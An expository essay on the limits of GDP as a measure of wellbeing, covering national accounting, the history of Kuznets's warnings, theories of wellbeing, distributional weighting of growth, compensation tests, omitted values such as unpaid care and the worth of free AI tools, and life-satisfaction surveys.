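# GDP, Societal Wellbeing and the Difficulty of Measuring Moral Judgements about Wealth

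## What GDP is, and what a measure of wellbeing would have to do

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a given period, usually a quarter or a year. It measures production, but governments, journalists and voters often read it as a measure of how well a society is doing. Economists have warned against this reading for almost as long as official figures have existed. They have also proposed substitutes: surveys of life satisfaction, indices that combine income with health and schooling, and social welfare functions, which are formulas that combine everyone's wellbeing into one ranking of states of society. Every substitute contains moral judgements about what makes a life good and how much one person's gain should count against another's loss. Those judgements are especially hard to settle when the question is whether it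 matters that a few people hold most of a country's wealth.

### Three routes to one total

The word "final" in the definition keeps statisticians from counting the same thing twice. Suppose a farmer sells wheat to a miller for 100, the miller sells flour to a baker for 160, and the baker sells bread to households for 250. The three sales add up to 510, but that total counts the value of the wheat three times and the value added by milling twice. GDP in this small economy is 250, the value of the bread. A statistician can calculate it from output by taking each producer's sales, subtracting what it bought from other producers, and adding up the results (100 + 60 + 90). Expenditure gives the same answer, since the final buyers spent 250 on bread. Income does too, because whatever the three businesses did not pay to one another went to somebody as wages, rent, interest or profit.

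The Bureau of Economic Analysis (2025), the agency that compiles the American figures, writes the expenditure total as

GDP = C + I + G + X − M

where C is what people buy, I is business investment, G is what government buys, X is exports and M is imports. The minus sign can look as though imports reduce production. They don't. Data on shop sales do not show which goods came from abroad, so the other terms contain imported goods, and subtracting M takes them out again. If the households above also buy 40 worth of foreign cheese, C is 290, M is 40 and GDP is still 250.

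These figures are nominal, which means they use the prices of the day. If the baker sells the same number of loaves next year at prices 10 per cent higher, and nothing else changes, nominal GDP rises to 275. Real GDP, which values both years' output at the prices of one reference period, does not change. "Growth" in the news almost always means growth in real GDP.

GDP is also a flow, an amount per year, whereas wealth is a stock, what somebody owns minus what they owe on a particular day. If two households each earn 50,000 a year, but one owns a 400,000 house outright while the other rents and has debts of 20,000, their wealth differs by 420,000. The United Nations' *Introduction* to the 2025 System of National Accounts, the manual that statistical offices around the world follow, separates balance sheets of assets and debts from the accounts of production, and puts changes in asset prices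 in another account. A stock market boom can therefore make the richest 1% much richer without adding anything to that year's GDP. An earthquake that flattens a city does not directly reduce GDP either, although the rebuilding adds to it.

GDP leaves out some production. The United Nations manual counts the food that a farming family grows for itself, a nanny's wages and an estimated rent for people who live in their own houses, but not the cooking, cleaning and child care that members of a household do for one another. When a parent hires a nanny to take over child care, GDP rises even if the child gets the same hours of care. The manual excludes unpaid household work because the large estimated values would obscure the market figures that policymakers need, and because everyone who cooks dinner would count as self-employed, which would make unemployment nearly impossible by definition.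 These are good reasons if the purpose is to manage an economy, but the manual concedes that the omission is a significant limitation for measuring economic wellbeing.

### Kuznets's warning, and what happened to it

Van de Ven (2022), in a course on national accounts, traces integrated accounts back to William Petty's work on England and Wales in 1665. The official American series began in the Great Depression. In 1932 Senator Robert La Follette, who believed that federal spending could end the slump, sponsored a resolution directing the Department of Commerce to estimate national income. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *The Evolution of U.S. National Income Accounting* (2020), the government lacked the information it needed to decide where to spend. Simon Kuznets, an economist on loan from the National Bureau of Economic Research, a private research institute, was "in full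 charge" of the resulting report. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *National Income, 1929-32* (1934) showed that national income had fallen by more than half.

In the same report, Kuznets warned Congress that a nation's welfare can "scarcely be inferred from a measurement of national income". Policy Research in Macroeconomics' *GDP* reproduces some of the surrounding passages. Kuznets feared that a definite number makes the thing measured seem more precise than it is. He also feared that people would abuse national income figures in particular, because opposing social groups fight over income and oversimplified arguments often win. His list of false inferences included the claim that a country with twice the income of another is twice "as well off". Such statements hold only with "a host of 'ifs'".

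Kane (2012), in *Measures and Motivations*, describes some of the problems with using national income estimates to measure welfare. The estimates left out household services. Market prices were a poor guide to welfare, partly because they depend on how income is distributed. Much of what people buy is also what Kuznets called regrettable necessities, such as travel to work, which people pay for in order to earn a living and would happily do without. *The Impolitic Wisdom of Simon Kuznets* quotes a passage showing that by 1937 he also wanted estimates that would subtract spending on armaments as a "dis-service".

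By early 1942 President Roosevelt was asking for $56 billion of defence spending in 1943, and analysts were subtracting this sum from forecasts of national income to see what would remain for everything else. They concluded that civilian use of resources would have to fall from $81 billion to $54 billion. Milton Gilbert, who by then directed the Commerce Department's estimates, argued that they had started from the wrong total. National income excluded business taxes, which could help pay for the war, and the cost of replacing worn-out equipment, which a country at war can postpone. Gilbert's alternative was gross national product (GNP), a close relative of GDP that covers what a country's residents earn, at home or abroad. GNP, broken down by type of spending, made the war programme look more attainable and showed much of the sacrifice falling on investment and durable goods, with less on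 food, clothing and shelter.

Kuznets objected that GNP treated all government spending as final product, so that more spending would raise measured growth whether or not anybody benefited. Gilbert's defence, as Kane reports it, was that GNP required the fewest judgements from the statistician, who had to ask who was buying but not whether the purchase was useful. This seems right for planning tank production, and GNP was also the natural instrument after the Employment Act of 1946 made the federal government responsible for steadying the economy. But Kuznets replied that one person's income is another's cost, so statisticians cannot identify the end products of economic activity without first deciding what that activity is for. His argument does not depend on the war. Declining to judge whether a purchase does any good is a sensible rule for measuring activity, but it does not help answer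 whether people are better off.

GDP still became the world's main measure of prosperity, a rise that Johnston (2026), in *Beyond GDP*, dates to the years after the United Nations published a comprehensive version of the manual in 1968. Growth rates are now policy targets, and GDP or national income per head helps determine which countries qualify for loans and aid. The manual's new second chapter, the United Nations' *National accounts and measures of wellbeing and sustainability*, repeats that GDP "cannot and should not" be treated as a direct measure of wellbeing, and admits that compilers have routinely given this advice to little effect. According to the Center for Global Development's *Beyond GDP*, GDP is still the number that governments watch most closely, more than ninety years after Kuznets's report. This is surely partly because it is available for nearly every country, every year,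 under common rules, an advantage that any rival measure has to compete with.

### What makes a life go well

A rival to GDP also needs an account of what wellbeing is. Philosophers use the word to mean how well a person's life goes for that person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* follows the usual division of theories into hedonism, desire theories and objective list theories. A statistician would collect quite different data depending on which theory they adopted.

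Hedonists hold that wellbeing is the balance of pleasure over pain in a person's experience. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, thought the value of a pleasure depended chiefly on its intensity and duration. To measure wellbeing on this view, a statistician would ask people at random moments of the day how they feel and add up the answers over time. The standard objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give you any experiences you liked, such as those of writing a great novel, while you lay plugged in and wrote nothing. Many people would refuse to plug in, apparently because they care about more than how life feels from the inside. Hedonists can reply that this intuition is unreliable, and the debate continues.

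On a desire theory, your life goes well to the extent that you get what you want. Economists adopted this view because they could observe people's choices but not their pleasure. A statistician who accepted it would record what people choose and what they give up for it, so market prices look like relevant evidence and GDP looks less arbitrary. But getting what you want does not always seem to make your life better. Derek Parfit imagined a free and always available drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong desire for itself every morning. If satisfied desires simply add up, starting to take it would be good for you. Or suppose an orphan raised in a monastery chooses to stay because he has no conception of any other life. One can repair the theory by counting only the desires people would have if they were fully informed, but purchases do not reveal those. A survey question about satisfaction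 with life as a whole probably does not either. People answer it by judging their lives, which fits neither hedonism nor a simple desire theory very well.

According to objective list theories, some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. Amartya Sen's capability approach, which focuses on what people are able to do and be, can be loosely grouped with these theories. For example, a person who fasts and a person who starves may eat equally little, but only the person fasting could choose to eat more. A statistician measuring wellbeing this way would record life expectancy, schooling, or whether people can see a doctor when ill. Critics call such lists elitist because someone has to draw them up on other people's behalf. Defenders can include autonomy on the list, and can reply that believing something is good for people doesn't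 justify forcing it on them.

Theories of wellbeing often agree. Illness, for example, usually hurts, people want to avoid it, and most lists of what is good for people include health or what it makes possible. The theories disagree about how badly off people are once they have got used to hardship, and a measure meant to show governments who is badly off can't easily leave those people out.

### From lives to numbers

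Suppose that Ana prefers a job in town to a job on a farm, and the farm job to unemployment. We can record this with the numbers 3, 2 and 1, or equally well with 100, 2 and 1, because an ordinal scale shows only order. On a cardinal scale, the sizes of the gaps also have meaning. On a temperature scale, for example, the step from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the step from 20 to 30. With a cardinal measure of Ana's wellbeing, we could say whether leaving unemployment did more for her than moving to town. We still could not say that she was "twice as well off" unless the scale had a meaningful zero, just as we cannot say that 20 degrees Celsius is twice as hot as 10. Kuznets's example fails for this reason too.

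If Ana rates her life at 5 and Ben rates his at 7, Ben may be better off, or he may just use high numbers more freely. A judgement that one person is better off than another, or gains more than another, is an interpersonal comparison. A government needs to compare levels of wellbeing to help whoever is worst off, and gains in wellbeing to produce the largest total. People make such comparisons all the time, as when a parent decides which child needs the doctor first. But an economist who looks only at choices can't make them, because Ana's purchases show only her own preferences, not how her gain compares with Ben's.

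The Pareto principle does not need them. It counts a change as an improvement if it makes someone better off and nobody worse off. Giving Ana 50 at no cost to Ben is therefore an improvement. The principle does not settle whether giving her 50 by taking 1 from Ben is an improvement, and nearly every tax, road or trade agreement likewise makes some people better off and others worse off. If a billionaire gains another billion and everyone else's life goes exactly as well as before, the principle counts that as an improvement. Someone who objects must either show that other people are worse off, perhaps because they have lost influence or standing, or reject the principle.

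The Gini coefficient is the most familiar measure of inequality. It runs from 0, when everyone has the same income, to 1, when one person in a large population has everything. It equals the average gap between each person's income and everyone's, including their own, divided by twice the average income. Five people with incomes of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 100 have a Gini of 0.4, as do five people with 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80. The richest person in the first group has half the total income, while the poorest in the second has nothing, and the coefficient doesn't show which is worse. Johnston complains that it depends heavily on how people in the upper middle are faring, and prefers to compare the top tenth's income with that of the bottom half, though choosing that ratio also involves a judgement about whose position matters.

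Anyone who wants to improve on GDP has to decide what counts as a person's good, whether that is feelings, satisfied preferences, a list of goods, or income as a stand-in for all of them. They also have to decide how to add up the good of different people, which means setting how much a gain to Ana counts against a loss to Ben. Third, they have to ask whether every moral complaint about a society is about the resulting distribution. For example, a tenant might have to flatter the landlord to keep a flat, while a neighbour has the same income, rent and reported contentment but a secure lease. If something is wrong in the tenant's situation but not in the neighbour's, and the data on them don't record it, no choice of weights will make the total reflect it.

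## How GDP weighs one person's gain against another's

The best argument for reading GDP growth as a gain in wellbeing starts with prices. Suppose bread costs 2 a loaf and Ana buys five loaves a week. The fifth loaf must be worth at least 2 to her, or she would have kept the money, and a sixth must be worth less than 2. The price is therefore a good estimate of what she would give for a little more bread, and the same goes for shoes and haircuts. If the things she buys change slightly and their total value at the old prices goes up, then what she gained is worth more to her than what she lost. In symbols, the change in her wellbeing is roughly

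Δu = λ × (p₁Δq₁ + p₂Δq₂ + ...)

where each p is a price, each Δq is the change in the amount she buys, and λ is her marginal utility of income, the wellbeing she gets from one more unit of income. Real GDP growth applies the sum in brackets to a whole country. National accountants often insist that wellbeing is not their business, but Blanchet and Fleurbaey (2026), in *Dépasser ou compléter le PIB*, a talk to French statisticians, argue that they depend on this reasoning anyway. It is hard to see what an aggregate of apples, pears and iPhones could mean without some reference to the satisfaction people get from them.

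The argument makes several assumptions about Ana's situation. She has to know what she is buying and benefit from it, which is doubtful for cigarettes or a badly explained pension. She has to be free to buy a little more or less at the going price, which someone on a waiting list for a flat can't do. The change has to be small. Water is cheap because we have plenty of it, so its price would greatly understate the harm of losing all of it. And the things that matter to her but that she doesn't buy, such as her working hours or the air in her street, must not have got worse.

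Adding Ana's gains to Ben's requires a further assumption, because each has their own λ, the wellbeing they get from an extra unit of income. Economists usually think λ falls as income rises, so an extra 100 adds more to a cleaner's wellbeing than to a surgeon's. If everyone gains, these differences matter little, since total wellbeing rises whatever the weights. If some people lose, the total at market prices is a reliable guide to the sum of wellbeing only when λ is the same for everyone. A government could in theory equalise λ by redistributing income, but no country has such a distribution.

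### Income-weighted and person-weighted growth

GDP is also total income, so we can split its growth among the people who receive it. (Some of the income stays inside companies, but the arithmetic is the same.) If s is a person's share of total income and g is the growth rate of their income, then

growth of the total = s₁g₁ + s₂g₂ + ... + sₙgₙ

Suppose nine people earn 10 each and a tenth earns 110, for a total of 200. Over the next year the nine lose 5% and the tenth gains 10%. The nine now have 85.5 between them and the tenth has 121, so the total is 206.5, a rise of 3.25%. The tenth person's growth rate has a weight of 55% in this figure, and each of the others has 5%. If we give all ten people the same weight, average growth is minus 3.5%. Median growth is minus 5%. Adamou, Berman and Peters (2020), in *The Two Growth Rates of the Economy*, describe the income-weighted rate as "one dollar,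 one vote" and the person-weighted rate as "one person, one vote".

Person-weighting is also a moral choice. It treats a 10% rise in income as equally good for everyone, so one extra unit of income counts eleven times as much for someone with 10 units as for someone with 110. Weale's *A democratic measure of national income growth* connects this weighting to the assumption that wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income, so each doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing. If extra income does even less for the rich than this assumption implies, person-weighted growth still gives their gains too much weight.

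Using logarithms also means that statisticians don't need to follow the same people over time. Adamou and colleagues show that the average growth of log income depends only on the geometric mean of incomes at the start and at the end. In the ten-person example, the geometric mean falls by 3.6%, close to the simple average. However, the measure doesn't change if two people swap incomes. It is also very sensitive to tiny incomes, so Adamou and colleagues left out the poorest tenth.

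They found that average income in the United States grew by 40% between 1980 and 2014, but by only 20% when they weighted people equally. Between 1966 and 1980, the person-weighted figure was slightly higher, at 16% compared with 13%. In France, the two rates stayed close throughout the half-century studied. Income-weighted growth can therefore mislead badly, but whether it does depends on the country and period.

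More recent American figures are less gloomy. According to BEA's *Distribution of U.S. Personal Income* (2026), average real income, adjusted for household size, grew by about 1.7% a year from 2000 to 2024. The rate was about 2.0% in the lowest few tenths of the distribution and about 1.4% in the highest few, except the top tenth, which did slightly better than average. Most of this pattern comes from the years after 2015, when wages at the bottom grew strongly and pandemic payments added to low incomes. From 2000 to 2007, the poorest tenth did worse than average. BEA also used a separate price index for each tenth, which reduced poorer households' apparent advantage in income growth because the prices they faced had risen faster.

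In France, 2023 looked much more like the ten-person example. Insee, the French statistical office, found that average real disposable income, again adjusted for household size, rose by 0.3%, so income-weighted growth was positive. But income fell by 4.6%, or 720 euros, for the poorest fifth, while it rose by 2.2%, or 1,410 euros, for the richest fifth. The government had ended emergency support payments for poorer households, and higher interest rates had raised what savers earned.

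Insee has also developed a "balanced growth indicator" that weights people equally. *Developing democratic measures of income growth* (2025), from the British economic statistics centre ESCoE, traces the indicator to research by Andrew Aitken and Martin Weale. Blanchet and Fleurbaey illustrate it with a country where 1% of the population receives half of GDP. If that group's income grows by 10% and nobody else's changes, GDP per head grows by 5%, but balanced growth is 0.1%. Brookings' *Measuring growth democratically* proposes a cruder version, which divides the population into tenths by income and averages their growth rates. This needs less data, but it still weights people by income within each tenth, so the richest 1% can dominate the figure for the top tenth.

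Poquiz and Nguyen (2025), in *Whose economic growth?*, removed the highest earners from the calculation. Without the income of the top 1%, American growth per head between 2013 and 2023 falls from 1.9% a year to 1.6%. Without the top 10%, it falls to 1.5%, just above the British figure of 1.4%. This differs from weighting people equally, because it gives the rich a weight of zero and still weights everyone else by income. The result also depends on using income. When they instead removed the consumption of the top 10%, for 2016 to 2023, average American growth stayed at 2%.

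### If the winners could pay the losers

A defender of GDP could reply that the tenth person in the ten-person example gained 11 while the others lost 4.5 between them, so the winner could make good every loss and keep 6.5. In 1939 Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks turned this reasoning into a test, under which a change is an improvement if the people who gain could compensate the people who lose and still come out ahead. The test appealed to economists who distrusted interpersonal comparisons, because it seemed to require knowing only what each person would pay or accept. Unlike under the Pareto principle, a change could also count as an improvement even if it left some people worse off.

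Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941 that a change can pass the test and undoing it can then pass too. Suppose Ana has two loaves and Ben has one bottle of wine, and both prefer having some of each. A plan to replace wheat with vines would leave Ana with one loaf and Ben with two bottles. Ben gains and Ana loses, but Ben could give Ana a bottle. She would then have a loaf and a bottle, which she prefers to two loaves, and he would have one bottle, as before. If he gave her slightly less than a full bottle, both could be better off, so the plan passes. Now suppose the plan goes through, Ben gives Ana nothing, and somebody proposes to bring back the wheat. Ana would gain a loaf and Ben would lose a bottle. But Ana could give Ben the extra loaf, and he prefers a loaf and a bottle to two bottles, so bringing back the wheat also passes.

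A change and its reversal can both raise real income, just as both can pass the compensation test. Suppose wine is scarce and costs more than bread. Replacing wheat with vines then raises total income at the old prices. If bread costs more than wine after the change, replanting wheat raises total income at the new prices. Scitovsky suggested approving a change only if it passes the test and its reversal fails. This removes the contradiction, but the result still depends on the distribution people happened to have in each situation.

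Paul Samuelson asked what it would take to avoid this dependence. For any stock of goods, a curve can show every combination of wellbeing that Ana and Ben could reach by sharing the goods differently. In the wheat and wine case the two curves cross, so which stock is better depends on how well off Ana and Ben are each supposed to be. We can say that a country could do better under any distribution only if one curve lies entirely outside the other. In *Evaluation of Real National Income* (1950), Samuelson argued that an index of national income cannot establish this, a result the encyclopedia entry *Paul Samuelson* lists among his main contributions to welfare economics. Market prices reflect what small changes are worth to people with their present incomes, and the prices would be different if Ana were rich and Ben poor.

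Even when the test gives a clear answer, it relies on the kind of interpersonal comparison it was supposed to avoid. If the tenth person in the earlier example actually hands over 4.5, nobody loses, and the change is already an improvement under the Pareto principle. If no money changes hands, nine people are poorer, even though the winner could have compensated them. Calling this an improvement means judging that the winner's gain of 11 matters more than the losers' combined loss of 4.5. That judgement counts every unit of money the same, whoever has it. Governments that apply distributional weights in cost-benefit analysis openly depart from this rule.

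Hicks thought that if a society approved every change that passed the compensation test, almost everyone would eventually come out ahead, because people who lost from one change would gain from another. This is plausible for a long run of road schemes in different towns, but it seems much less plausible when the same people keep gaining. Other economists would choose whatever makes total income largest and leave fairness to the tax system, which is reasonable if redistributive taxes follow. But then GDP growth alone isn't enough to judge whether a change was morally good, because that also depends on the taxes.

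### What GDP leaves out, and why

Some gains and losses have no market price, and GDP usually counts them as zero. The largest obvious case is unpaid care, such as the child care a parent stops providing after hiring a nanny. Including unpaid work can make growth look faster. *Measuring the Right Things Reveals a Stronger Europe* (Brosio and Giovannini, 2026) cites official British estimates that output per hour grew by 7.2% between 2005 and 2018 on the standard definition, and by 8.7% when unpaid work at home is included. Johnston suggests reclassifying state support for pregnancy, child care and home care as wages. GDP would stay the same, but the accounts would present care as work instead of welfare.

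GDP also leaves out leisure. If everyone works 50 hours a week instead of 40 and produces the same amount per hour, GDP rises by a quarter, with nothing subtracted for the lost free time. A country that uses higher productivity to take longer holidays may show no GDP growth.

GDP includes the sale of natural resources but doesn't subtract their depletion, so a country that pumps and sells its oil has a higher GDP this year even though it has less oil left. The 2025 System of National Accounts, which the United Nations Statistical Commission approved in March 2025, changes this for net domestic product. It counts depletion as a cost of production and makes natural capital a separate class of assets (UN Statistics Division, 2025). ISWGNA (2024), the group of international agencies responsible for the manual, defined net domestic product as GDP minus both the wear on fixed capital and the depletion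 of natural resources. It called growth in this figure the "conceptually preferred measure of economic growth", to be used alongside GDP. The IMF (2026) has made experimental estimates that approximate depletion using the net operating surplus of mining and drilling companies, which is roughly their profits. Governments aim to adopt the changes by 2029 or 2030, according to Changemakr Asia, so nearly all published growth rates are still based on GDP.

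Insee also deducts a cost for greenhouse gas emissions. Blanchet and Fleurbaey give the French results for 2023: GDP was 2,822 billion euros, net domestic product was 2,294 billion, and the figure after emissions was 2,200 billion. The emissions deduction is only 4%, but that is a poor guide to whether France can keep living this way. Net saving is a better guide, and after the same deduction it was minus 133 billion euros, so the country was consuming more than it produced. One weakness they point out is that the calculation adds different kinds of investment together, which seems to imply that enough new factories, even polluting ones, would make the economy sustainable.

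Repair has the opposite problem, because it does have a price. If a factory pollutes a river and the town spends 5 million on filters, GDP includes the 5 million, although the townspeople only get back the clean water they had. Ideally the accounts would subtract the damage first, but statisticians would then have to decide which purchases only restore what people have lost. This is difficult for public spending on security, which Blanchet and Fleurbaey mention, because some of it makes people safer than before and some only keeps up with new dangers.

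GDP includes public services, but hardly anyone pays a market price for a state school, so statisticians value it mostly by what it costs to run, including teachers' pay. This is better than leaving it out, since a doctor does as much good in a public hospital as in a private practice. But cost may be a poor guide to what a service is worth to the people who use it. Including public services greatly reduces measured inequality. In Insee's figures for 2023, the richest tenth of French people had 7.1 times the disposable income of the poorest tenth, but the ratio fell to 3.7 once Insee added health care, schooling and other services in kind. If the services in poor districts are worse than their cost suggests, the second ratio is too low. Johnston would still like the income measure that includes such services to be commonly used alongside GDP.

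### Free digital services and AI

People use search engines, maps and chatbots without paying, so much of their value to users does not appear in GDP. Blanchet and Fleurbaey argue that a free service is the limiting case of a falling price. Statisticians already try to record the benefit when the price of a phone call drops from 10 to 1, and it would be odd to treat the benefit as a different subject when the price reaches 0. This is a good answer to some accountants' objection that the value of free services is a question about wellbeing and lies outside their job.

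Erik Brynjolfsson and his collaborators have proposed a measure called GDP-B (B for "benefits"), which gives free goods an estimated price and adds a term for what new goods contribute to growth (Brynjolfsson, 2025). The data come from choice experiments. In one, described in *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026), the researchers asked American users whether they would give up all AI tools, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, for one month for a sum of money. Each person saw one amount, chosen at random from seven between $1 and $500. The researchers used the share who refused each amount to estimate how much users would need to be paid. In March 2026 the average was $124.50 a month. Multiplied by 115 million users and twelve months, this makes $172 billion a year, up from $116 billion in July 2025. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI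 worth?* puts the figure for July 2026 at $183 billion. The latest increase came from new users, since the average valuation fell slightly.

The median valuation of AI in March 2026 was only about $11.50 a month. If every user valued AI at the median, the total would be roughly $16 billion instead of $172 billion. Most of the benefit therefore goes to a fairly small group who would need a great deal of money to give it up. Adding up dollar valuations faces the same objection as GDP, because someone with little money may accept $50 to give up a tool that matters to them a great deal. In this study, though, income was only weakly related to the answers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also warn that people may answer hypothetical questions differently from real ones. The true average could be higher, because 12% of respondents refused even $500 and the calculation counts no valuation above that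 amount.

Adding the $183 billion to GDP as it stands would be a mistake because, as OECD's *Measuring natural resources* explains, national accounts record exchange value, what things sell for, whereas a survey like this one estimates welfare value. Bread and tap water are also worth far more to people than they pay for them, and GDP leaves out that surplus too. Korinek and McKelvey's *Measuring the AI Economy* (2026) stays closer to the national accounts' approach. It estimates how much AI the United States produces, through both running and developing models, and adjusts for quality using the prices developers pay for access to models.

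The 2025 System of National Accounts treats data as an asset, so a company that builds up a useful database has made an investment. This is one of twelve conceptual changes proposed in a United Nations list, four of which affect gross or net domestic product. It will raise measured output in some industries, but it does not count the benefit users get from a free map or chatbot.

### What can still be said for GDP

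Statistical offices publish a first estimate of GDP within weeks of the end of a quarter, while Insee's figures on who gained and who lost in 2023 came out in April 2026. Those figures also rest on more assumptions than GDP does, and Insee warns that they may slightly understate how much the lowest wages rose. GDP can also be compared across countries, and Johnston counts the long continuity of staff and methods in official statistics as an advantage that any new set of accounts would take years to match. Carnot, Houriez and Roux (2023), who work at Insee, accept that GDP gives no information on inequality or the environment, but they want to keep it and add to the accounts.

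Countries with a higher GDP per head tend to be healthier, and fewer of their children die young. The demographer Samuel Preston showed in 1975 that life expectancy rises steeply with national income per head among poor countries and much more slowly among rich ones. So for a very poor country, doubling GDP is usually good by almost any standard, even if GDP weighs people's gains badly. But Preston also estimated that rising incomes explained only 10 to 25% of the increase in world life expectancy between the 1930s and the 1960s, with the rest due to other causes such as better medicine and public health. If the relation also flattens among individuals, the same extra income does much less for survival when it goes to someone who is already rich.

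## Asking people how satisfied they are

A government can also ask people how their lives are going instead of inferring it from what they buy. The British statistical office asks, "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?", and people answer from 0 (not at all) to 10 (completely). The other common question is the Cantril ladder, named after Hadley Cantril, whose team first used it in an American survey in 1959. People imagine a ladder with the worst possible life for them at the bottom and the best at the top, and say where they stand. Statisticians average the answers. According to *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?* (Prati and Senik, 2026), 85% of the OECD countries that have a national wellbeing framework use life satisfaction, and the British Treasury encourages officials to judge policies by their effects on it.

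Mean reported satisfaction is an attractive alternative to GDP because it gives everyone the same weight, while GDP growth weights people by their income. It can also reflect a divorce or a quieter street without anyone having to put a price on them, and people decide for themselves how much such things matter.

But suppose Ana's score rises from 3 to 4 while Ben's falls from 8 to 7. The mean stays the same, but we can conclude that total wellbeing does too only if we assume that the scale is cardinal, with equal steps, and that Ana and Ben use it in the same way. *The Comparability of Subjective Scales*, a paper from the Happier Lives Institute, compares these assumptions to measuring sticks. For there to be a stick at all, people must feel satisfaction in amounts. The sticks could then be bent, they could change length over time, or different people could have sticks of different lengths.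 These three faults come in degrees, and a slightly bent stick is still useful.

### Equal steps

Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang argued in 2019 that unequal steps on a satisfaction scale can reverse almost any comparison of average satisfaction. The table compares two towns with three people each. Its right-hand columns show what happens if the upper steps of the scale are larger than the lower ones, so that a person's true wellbeing is their answer squared and divided by 10.

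| | Answers | Mean | Wellbeing with larger upper steps | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northtown | 6, 6, 6 | 6.0 | 3.6, 3.6, 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Southtown | 3, 5, 9 | 5.7 | 0.9, 2.5, 8.1 | 3.8 |

Southtown is now ahead, although nobody has changed their answer and a higher answer still means a better life. The reversal depends on the one very satisfied person in Southtown. If the answers there were 3, 5 and 6, no stretching could put it ahead, because at least as many people in Northtown as in Southtown would have reached each level. Comparing medians also avoids the problem, since the middle person in Northtown scores higher on either scale. But a government that aimed to raise the median would get no credit for raising the person at 3 to 4.

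Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, asked 1,127 people in Britain and the United States to rate their lives and then place the scale's numbers along a line, with gaps that matched how they had used the scale. The numbers started in random positions, so people could not produce equal spacing by leaving them where they were. Each person's spacing was scored from 0, for equal steps, to 1, where a single step covers the entire scale. After adjustments for careless answers, the average was 0.17, and about a third of people said they had meant the steps to be equal. Comparing people's ratings of their own height from 0 to 10 with their height in centimetres gave a similar figure of about 0.14. The scales people use are therefore only mildly uneven, but the squared scale in the table scores 0.19, so mild unevenness can be enough to reverse the order of two means that are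 close.

Kaiser and Lepinteur also re-ran the regressions in 73 economics papers on wellbeing, which contain more than 28,000 estimates. For about 60% of the estimates, some way of stretching the scale would reverse the sign. The share falls to 25% if the scale can stretch only about as much as it did on average in the experiment. Most of these estimates are for background variables that the papers never printed, and plausible stretching reversed hardly any of the statistically significant main results. Bond and Lang's objection is right in principle, but it gives little reason to doubt that unemployment makes people less satisfied.

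Unequal steps between points on the satisfaction scale are a bigger problem for claims about how much something matters than for claims about whether it helps. In American data on 1.2 million people, assuming equal steps implies that someone with the median income of $54,000 would need about $226,000 more a year to make up for being unemployed. If the steps are modestly unequal, the figure could be anywhere from $186,000 to $312,000. A government choosing between a job programme and a tax cut needs to know this trade-off, not just that both would help.

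### The Easterlin paradox

In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin raised a more basic doubt about growth. Easterlin and O'Connor write in *The Easterlin Paradox* (2020) that richer people and richer countries are happier at any one time, but over the long run happiness does not grow faster in countries where income grows faster. They attribute this mainly to social comparison. If only Ana gets a pay rise, she feels better off compared with the people around her, but if everyone's pay doubles, she feels no better off than before. On this view, long-run GDP growth would do little for wellbeing even if everybody shared in it.

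Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers replied in 2008 with data on more countries. They found that satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income at about the same rate within countries and between them, and that the evidence over time is similar, though less precise. They found no level of income beyond which satisfaction stopped rising. They also argued that changes in the surveys explained some well-known cases in which satisfaction seemed to stay flat as a country grew richer. In Japan, for example, the wording of the question changed several times during the decades of fast growth, and satisfaction rose between those changes. They accepted that the United States was an exception.

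In *Paradox Lost?*, Easterlin replied that the critics had confused long-run trends with booms and recessions. Satisfaction and GDP both fall when many people lose their jobs, and both recover afterwards, but this is little evidence of what forty years of growth does to satisfaction. O'Connor (2026), in *The Easterlin Paradox*, still calls the paradox controversial and often misunderstood.

Part of the difficulty is that the disputed effect is small. *The Easterlin Paradox at 50* (Oparina, Clark and Layard, 2026) estimates that doubling income raises wellbeing by 0.3 points out of 10. An economy growing by 2% a year takes about 35 years to double, so researchers are looking for a rise of 0.3 points over that time, and a change in the survey could easily hide that rise or produce a similar one. The paper finds that income clearly raises wellbeing in low-income countries and that the evidence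 for middle-income countries is mixed. In rich countries, it finds no significant effect of income after controlling for social variables such as health and social support. But if money improves people's health and better health makes them more satisfied, controlling for health leaves out part of money's effect.

### Harder to please, or stricter markers

If incomes rise and reported satisfaction doesn't, people may have got used to their better lives and feel no better than before. Economists call this the hedonic treadmill. Or people may feel better but mark more strictly, because the best life they can imagine has improved too. Prati and Senik call this rescaling, and write it as

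R = (h − k) / d

where h is how satisfied a person really is, measured on the scale of some starting year, and R is the number they report. If the whole scale moves up by two points (k = 2, d = 1), someone whose satisfaction is 8 reports 6. If the scale stretches by a tenth from a fixed bottom (k = 0, d = 1.1), the same person reports 7.3.

Answers about the present can't separate the two explanations, so Prati and Senik used surveys that also asked about the past. In 1959 Americans' answers averaged 6.58 on the ladder. In 1964 a new sample averaged 6.81 for the present and 5.92 for five years earlier. If people remembered how they had felt but marked it on their new scale, the gap between 6.58 and 5.92 shows how much the scale had changed. Poor memory could explain some of the gap, so the researchers also interviewed about 1,600 Americans twice, two weeks apart, when the scale should hardly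 have changed. People remembered their earlier satisfaction as 0.12 points lower than they had reported it.

Linking such gaps from 1959 to 2008 gives a corrected series for American satisfaction that roughly doubles if the scale only shifted, and reaches about two and a half times its starting level if the scale only stretched. Reported satisfaction shows no clear trend over the same period, apart from jumps when the source of the data changed. The correction can also produce a decline. Ukrainians reported about the same satisfaction in 2023, during the Russian invasion, as in 2018, but the corrected figure falls by almost two points. In France, 2020 was one of the happiest years on record in the raw answers, despite the lockdowns, but the corrected series shows a decline.

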